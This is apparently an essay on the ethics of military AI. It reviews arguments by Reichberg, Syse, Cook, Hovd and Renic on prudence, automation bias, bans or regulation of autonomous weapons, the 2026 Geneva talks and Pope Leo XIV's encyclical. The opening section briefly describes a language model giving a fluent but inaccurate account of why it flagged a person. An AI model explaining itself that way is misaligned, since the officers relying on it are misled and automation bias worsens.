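Reichberg and Syse leave several questions open. One is the role of emotion. Armies often admire Stoic calm, but doubt, distrust or remorse might make an officer look at a list again. Another is whether an AI system that can use language is a trustworthy partner for dialogue, which the Socratic tradition considers essential for developing virtue and making good decisions. In 2021 this was largely a question about the future. Now an officer could ask a language model why it flagged a man and get a fluent reply. The reply may not describe what actually produced the flag, and a persuasive one could make automation bias worse. A model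 that gave the officer reasons against its own recommendation would be more useful, and a better partner for Socratic dialogue.

### Prudence, storytelling and fear

Syse took some of these questions further with Martin Cook, an emeritus professor at the US Naval War College, in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (2023). They start from Plato's dialogues, where one definition of courage is knowing what to fear and one of moderation is knowing oneself. They think moderation is at risk when soldiers feel almost all-powerful and physically safe.

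Reichberg and Syse think prudence includes judging how far to trust a system. One of them interviewed several commanders of ships with AEGIS, a naval combat system that can defend a ship against missiles by itself. The commanders were very reluctant to put it in autonomous mode and would consider doing so only in the most contested environments.

Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 his warning system reported an American nuclear attack. His orders were to pass the alert on, but he treated it as false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. Unlike the hurried officer, Petrov weighed the machine's report against what he already knew. This is a single case, and people remember it because he was right. Syse and Cook admit that if he had been wrong, it would have been disastrous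 for the Soviet Union. They want soldiers to learn when to trust a system and when to override it, and they warn that too much caution can also get people killed.

Syse and Cook add a virtue of their own, storytelling. Most people who use AI will never understand it in detail, so they need someone to explain it in terms that make clear what they are doing. One of them describes walking into a restaurant that looked familiar. His daughter told him to check Google, which showed that he had been there about a year before. He had once ticked a box letting Google use his location, and no one had told him what that would mean in practice. Following Aristotle, Syse and Cook treat good storytelling as a mean between purely technical language and fantasy, whether rosy or terrifying.

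In the invented town, a translator could tell an officer that five of every six people on the list are civilians. The officer would understand that at once, whereas "95 percent accurate" is just as true but misleading. Syse and Cook suggest that perhaps every maker of high-technology weapons should have to employ a chief storytelling officer. A manufacturer seems the wrong place for one, since it would rather quote the 95 percent figure.

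Reichberg and Syse do not expect AI to be fully explainable to its users, just as most people cannot fully explain how their cars work. They want AI tested rigorously enough for commanders to be confident that certain inputs will produce reliable outputs, and they want commanders to keep watching for failures. They presume that people will usually have time to examine each suggestion when AI proposes targets such as tanks or command posts.

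Neither safeguard is enough in the invented example. Tests can show how often the system flags fighters and civilians, but not how many fighters live in this town, and the 16 percent depends on both. The soldier can also run short of time because the list is long, even if no single target is urgent.

Syse and Cook end by hoping that a rational fear of these weapons, shared by rival states, could lead to agreed restraint. Fear also has a place in their account of courage, since an individual soldier needs to know what to be afraid of. This at least partly answers the 2021 question about emotion.

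### Institutions that lose the skill

Sigurd Hovd, who also works at PRIO, thinks Vallor looks for de-skilling in the wrong place. Hovd argues that if soldiers could learn military virtue only in war, civilians would be in no position to oversee an army, and most soldiers would see too little fighting to become virtuous. Both he and Vallor discuss Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been active in the scouts and his church. Hovd sees no reason why such a person could not bring the same character to supervising machines.

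Hovd thinks the loss is more likely to occur in institutions. When the American professional basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket, he notes, very tall stars lost some of their advantage although their abilities had not changed. An officer can likewise keep his virtues but become less able to act on them because the organisation around him has changed. Hovd draws on Reichberg's reading of Aquinas, in which giving an order and carrying one out both require prudence directed at the common good. Neither the commander nor the soldier can achieve that good alone, so each depends on the institution that connects them. Hovd does not much mind if moral knowledge moves from soldiers into software and procedures, provided the institution as a whole keeps it.

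His account fits decision support well. Suppose analysts, a lawyer and a commander used to spend a day on each proposed target, and one officer now receives 590 names before evening. The officer may be as conscientious as any of them, but the army has removed most of the points where someone might have noticed a mistake. Training the officer in prudence would help less than shortening the list or adding reviewers. But Petrov's case shows why institutions cannot replace individual judgment. Procedure required him to pass the alarm on, and he had to recognize for himself that the procedure was wrong.

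### Advice on whether to go to war

Political leaders may also take advice from AI. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) considers how this would affect decisions about using force. Renic looks at two standards from just war thinking, that a war should have a reasonable prospect of success and that a limited strike should not be likely to escalate into open war. Both require forecasts, so they seem suited to AI. Renic concedes that humans have a dismal record at such forecasts. In 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A machine also feels no desire for revenge and is immune to groupthink.

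Renic's doubts are partly technical, since biased data produce biased forecasts and language models sometimes generate false claims. His deeper worry is about what counts as success. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country, and no amount of data can settle which. In Libya in 2011, a good system would have correctly predicted NATO's quick military victory, but leaders would have learned nothing from that forecast about the political collapse that followed. Renic fears that leaders who receive a precise probability will stop asking what a war is for. They would lose what he calls a tragic sensibility, an awareness that foresight has limits and ambition in war is dangerous.

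Renic supports this mainly with historical examples, which do not clearly count against AI. Without any AI, American officials in Vietnam fixed on enemy body counts and neglected Vietnamese politics and culture. A leader today could ask a language model what might happen to Libya after its government fell, and might well get a useful answer. But the leader would have to think of asking, and he expects a confident forecast to weaken that habit.

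## Whether to ban or regulate AI weapons, and Reichberg's reading of the 2026 encyclical

Governments could settle some of these questions before any soldier faces them by agreeing which weapons nobody may build or use. Reichberg and Syse left this choice out of their 2021 chapter. Reichberg took it up alone in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short article about *Future Peace*, a book by the retired American general Robert Latiff. He calls efforts to ban lethal autonomous weapons "increasingly quixotic", because states are very unlikely to give up technologies that matter more and more to their military planning. He would rather have states regulate the weapons. Syse and Martin Cook hope that fear might lead rival states to agree on restraint, which is consistent with either a ban or regulation.

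### Safety as common ground

Reichberg thinks rival governments that agree on little else could agree on safety. Every government wants to protect its own soldiers and citizens from weapons that malfunction, and none wants to start a war by accident. He cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who compared AI and cyber weapons to biological ones because all three spread easily and can harm friend and foe alike. Reichberg offers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent for an agreement.

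The agreement would depend heavily on testing. Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic, whom Reichberg cites with approval, want states to publish the criteria by which they test and review AI weapons. Doing so would show rivals that they could be equally careful without falling behind. But publishing criteria only shows what a state has promised. A rival cannot easily check that the software in a drone is the version that passed the tests. Missile silos are easier to verify because inspectors can count them. Testing is also slow. The head of a Norwegian defence company told Reichberg that it can take more than eight years for advanced systems, and AI companies now replace their best models within months.

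Reichberg also wants arms control to cover more than autonomous weapons. Armies already use decision-support systems widely, and a human who gives the final order can still make a disastrous mistake by relying on a system's output under severe time pressure. He does favour some prohibitions, and hopes states will keep computers out of nuclear command functions altogether because an error there would be unacceptable. The American and Chinese presidents took a step in this direction in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

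He is less definite about machine learning. Older automation, such as the AEGIS system on warships, follows rules that engineers understand well and have tested for years. Deep learning is much harder to predict, and Reichberg asks Latiff whether its risks are so hard to reduce that armies should ban it from targeting. He doesn't answer the question, but he suggests that greater precision and fewer civilian deaths might outweigh the risks, provided the enemy's technology is inferior. That condition may be hard to meet, since he also expects rivals to compete.

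### The Holy See's position and the talks in Geneva

Reichberg was one of the Vatican's outside advisers when he published this, but the Vatican's diplomats wanted something stricter. Catholic News Agency (2024) reported that in August 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero asked states in Geneva for a binding treaty and for an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons until they had one. The Holy See Mission (2025) compared weapons without meaningful human control to landmines, which any passing civilian can set off. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Holy See again asked for a moratorium and a treaty, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets.

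The Church's main reason is the dignity objection. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026), Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV have both held that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in the Global South, adds an argument about justice in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). He expects people who can neither build nor resist autonomous weapons to suffer most from them. He would prohibit those designed to target people and strictly limit others.

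Under a proposal like Owuamanam's, states would ban some weapons and regulate the rest, and Reichberg wants roughly the same. The two disagree about where to draw the line and whether a treaty is worth having if the main military powers stay out. The 1997 landmine treaty is evidence for both sides. Most states gave up the mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but several members have recently withdrawn. Public disapproval already has some effect too. Reichberg notes that in its 2022 strategy for military AI, the British government used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" only once and preferred phrases such as "human-machine teaming", probably to avoid a public argument.

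The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Reichberg wrote that the talks had "largely broken down", but they have since recovered more than he expected. On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. The group's chair presented the report's contents at a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

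Russia accepted the report, although Reichberg had thought it highly unlikely that Russia would negotiate at all. But its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

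The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Campaigners said most states supported work towards a treaty, and they blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

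Reichberg was right that a ban would be hard to get, but binding regulation faces the same obstacle, since Russia objects to any new restriction. The experts agreed mostly on risk, testing the limits of control, and accountability, where he had expected consensus to be possible. They were still discussing only lethal autonomous weapons, so his proposal to include decision support has made no progress there. Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves, as supporters of the landmine treaty did, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

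### Whether the weapons make war more likely

One argument for strict limits is that leaders will go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers are at risk. Reichberg and Syse reported this argument in 2021. Latiff makes it too, and adds that a system nobody fully understands could start a war by mistake. Reichberg finds both claims plausible but asks for evidence beyond intuition.

Reichberg mentions two scholars who give reasons for doubt. Stephanie Carvin traces the pursuit of risk-free war to American overconfidence after the 1991 Gulf War. Reichberg says that if she is right, a Norwegian or Indian force might own the same weapons without fighting more often. Nathan Leys argues that autonomous weapons could help leaders calm a crisis. Leaders could explain an incursion as a malfunction, and would feel less pressure to retaliate for a lost machine because destroyed weapons "do not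 have grieving families". Leys also points out that stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States strike at little risk, so autonomy may not change much.

Leys's argument is mainly about preventing a crisis from getting worse, whereas Latiff's is about starting wars. A government might treat the loss of a drone as minor and, for the same reason, be quicker to send one. The malfunction excuse is also risky because a state that can credibly blame an accident can stage one. The excuse also requires the state's rival to accept that nobody was at fault, which is incompatible with Reichberg and Syse's view of AI as a tool.

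Reichberg adds his own concern, which he calls the security dilemma. One state sees that another will soon have a decisive military advantage, and attacks while it still can. AI could make this more likely because, as Regan and Davidovic warn, a force that operates at machine speed may seem to have such an advantage. The danger does not depend on how safe anyone's soldiers are. Even without a war, a state afraid of falling behind might field weapons it has not properly tested. This is a serious problem for Reichberg's hope that states can find common ground on safety, since each state wants its rivals to test carefully but has a reason to hurry its own tests.

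### The Rwanda case

By May 2026 Reichberg accepted that technology can make leaders more willing to use force, by increasing distance and reducing the risk to their own soldiers. He told katolsk.no (2026), the website of the Catholic Church in Norway, that this is not always bad. He said a million people died in Rwanda and nothing was done because no country would put its own personnel at risk: "The threshold was simply too high." He asked what would have happened if countries had used autonomous weapons instead.

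Fear of casualties did matter in 1994. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the UN Security Council cut the force to a fraction of its size. The peacekeepers who stayed protected thousands of people, so "nothing was done" is too strong. But Reichberg is right that anyone considering the wars these weapons might cause should also consider the massacres they might stop.

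The Rwanda example is a much weaker argument for autonomy than for fighting from a distance. Many of the killers were militiamen and neighbours with machetes, who attacked people in homes and churches and at roadblocks. A machine overhead would have had to distinguish a killer with a machete from a farmer carrying one, or from a victim fighting back. It might have guarded a church full of refugees, much like the armed turret with an announced zone, but it would still have needed a way to let more refugees in. Remotely piloted drones would have kept the rescuers just as safe while leaving these decisions to people, which is Leys's point about autonomy.

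Risk to soldiers was only one obstacle. American officials considered jamming the radio station that urged the killers on, which would have endangered few Americans, but decided against it partly because of cost and legal objections. Similar objections may keep a government from sending robots, even if doing so would spare its soldiers.

Weapons that make it less risky for a government to carry out a rescue also make aggression less risky. Reichberg limits his claim to situations where force should be used, but governments would not limit the weapons to those situations. He may still be right on balance, because stopping one genocide could outweigh the harm of many smaller unjust wars. Judging this would require some idea of how often governments use low-risk weapons to rescue people and how often they use them for anything else, which is the kind of evidence he asked for in 2024.

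### What Leo XIV calls outdated

The interview was about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical, or major teaching letter, published on 25 May 2026. Most of the public argument about what it says on war concerned one sentence in paragraph 192. There, Leo XIV (2026) writes that people have too often used "just war" theory to justify any kind of war and that the theory "is now outdated", but he keeps "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

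Reichberg thinks Leo is rejecting only wars of choice, in which a state that believes others have violated its rights uses force to settle the dispute. He told katolsk.no that many people accepted such wars in the nineteenth century because there was no international system for resolving disputes. Pius XII called the idea out of date in 1944, and John XXIII rejected it again in 1963. On this reading, much of the disagreement is about the word "war". Reichberg recalls an archbishop who told him that just war was a thing of the past. When Reichberg answered that Ukraine was fighting one, the archbishop replied, "That's not war, that's defense."

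The rest of the encyclical supports Reichberg's reading well. In a note to paragraph 192, Leo warns against an overly broad idea of legitimate defence that would allow preventive attacks, the kind of war the security dilemma produces. In paragraph 197 he objects that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", contrary to the principle that force is a last resort. In paragraph 199 he insists that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. These are just war criteria, and the theologian Tobias Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, agrees with Reichberg that Leo uses them himself. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* lists the philosopher Edward Feser on the same side. But Winright thinks Leo's position is closest to a conditional pacifism that opposes war in principle and accepts some force to defend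 or protect people.

Others see a real break. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* describes the sentence as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history and from Leo's own Augustinian tradition. A papal expert interviewed in Fordham Now's *Fordham Papal Expert Unpacks Pope Leo’s Encyclical on AI* considers it an important change and evidence that Catholic teaching can evolve. Winright quotes Leo later telling journalists that the theory comes from centuries when people could not imagine today's weapons. That sounds like a criticism of the theory itself, though John XXIII also appealed to the destructive force of modern weapons and concluded only that war is no longer a fit way to repair an injustice.

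Reichberg says that Leo leaves the moral reflection of thinkers like Aquinas intact. But a war over Aquinas's own example of a just cause, a state's refusal to make amends, looks very much like the kind Reichberg calls outdated, a difficulty he does not mention in the interview. The best reply starts from Aquinas's reason for forbidding private wars, which is that a higher court can hear the grievance. Since 1945 states have had something like a higher court too, so the same reasoning now restricts them, except when the system fails and they have to defend themselves. This reply keeps Aquinas's principle but rules out many of the wars he would have allowed.

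Reichberg's example of Rwanda is harder to reconcile with the encyclical, because a country that sent troops there would not have been defending itself, and in paragraphs 192 and 197 Leo mentions only self-defence. Older teaching does allow a rescue, and Winright quotes John Paul II, who wrote in 2000 that when other means fail it is "legitimate and even obligatory" to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population. Francis agreed in 2014 that one may stop such an aggressor, but added, "I don't say bomb, make war". Reichberg's example therefore holds only if John Paul II's teaching remains in force alongside the stricter words of 2026.

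### Control without continuous intervention

Leo does not reject military AI as such. In paragraph 183 he grants that it can help protect civilians, then warns that it can lower the threshold for using force and shield people from responsibility. Reichberg emphasises the benefit. He told katolsk.no that AI differs from nuclear and biological weapons because it can be used for good, such as shooting down incoming missiles or identifying civilians on a battlefield.

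Paragraph 200 contains three requirements. People must be able to trace decisions, so that humans remain accountable for them. Humans must control decisions about lethal force. And states need an international framework to restrain the arms race and protect civilians. Reichberg supports all three, but he thinks "control" does not have to mean continuous human intervention.

He is clearly right about missile defence. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react, and the target is a missile rather than a person. The captain can keep control by deciding beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and by watching for errors. Constant intervention doesn't guarantee control either, since an officer who approves 590 names one by one in an afternoon may control very little.

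Weapons that target people raise a different question. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, Leo writes that nobody may hand over a decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes", and that it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Because this rules out automated processes as well as opaque ones, making the software transparent would not be enough. Whether Reichberg's view is compatible with the passage depends on which decision Leo means. If he means the choice of each target, a human has to make every one, which rules out weapons that operate without a human in the loop. If he means the decision to launch, a commander might meet the requirement by strictly limiting the area, the time and the kind of target, even without knowing exactly whom the weapon will kill, as artillery officers often don't when they fire a shell.

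The second reading is easier to defend for a weapon sent against tanks in an empty desert than for one that searches a town for fighters. In the town, the machine would make the judgment most likely to go wrong, and the commander could not have made it in advance. Leo's later wording is a little looser. On 30 October 2026 he asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of the use of force (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). A person who watches and can veto an attack might provide that. But the Holy See's request in Geneva for a ban on weapons that choose people as targets is hard to reconcile with Reichberg's view when the target is a person.

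The requirement to trace decisions could be even more demanding. If it means that someone must be able to reconstruct why a system picked a target, it would rule out much of today's deep learning and bring Reichberg close to the ban on machine learning in targeting that he raised with Latiff. If it means only that records must show who tested, approved and launched the weapon, armies could meet it now. A victim's family could then learn who launched the weapon, though perhaps not why the system picked their relative. This second meaning fits both Leo's stated concern with accountability and Reichberg's view of AI as a tool.
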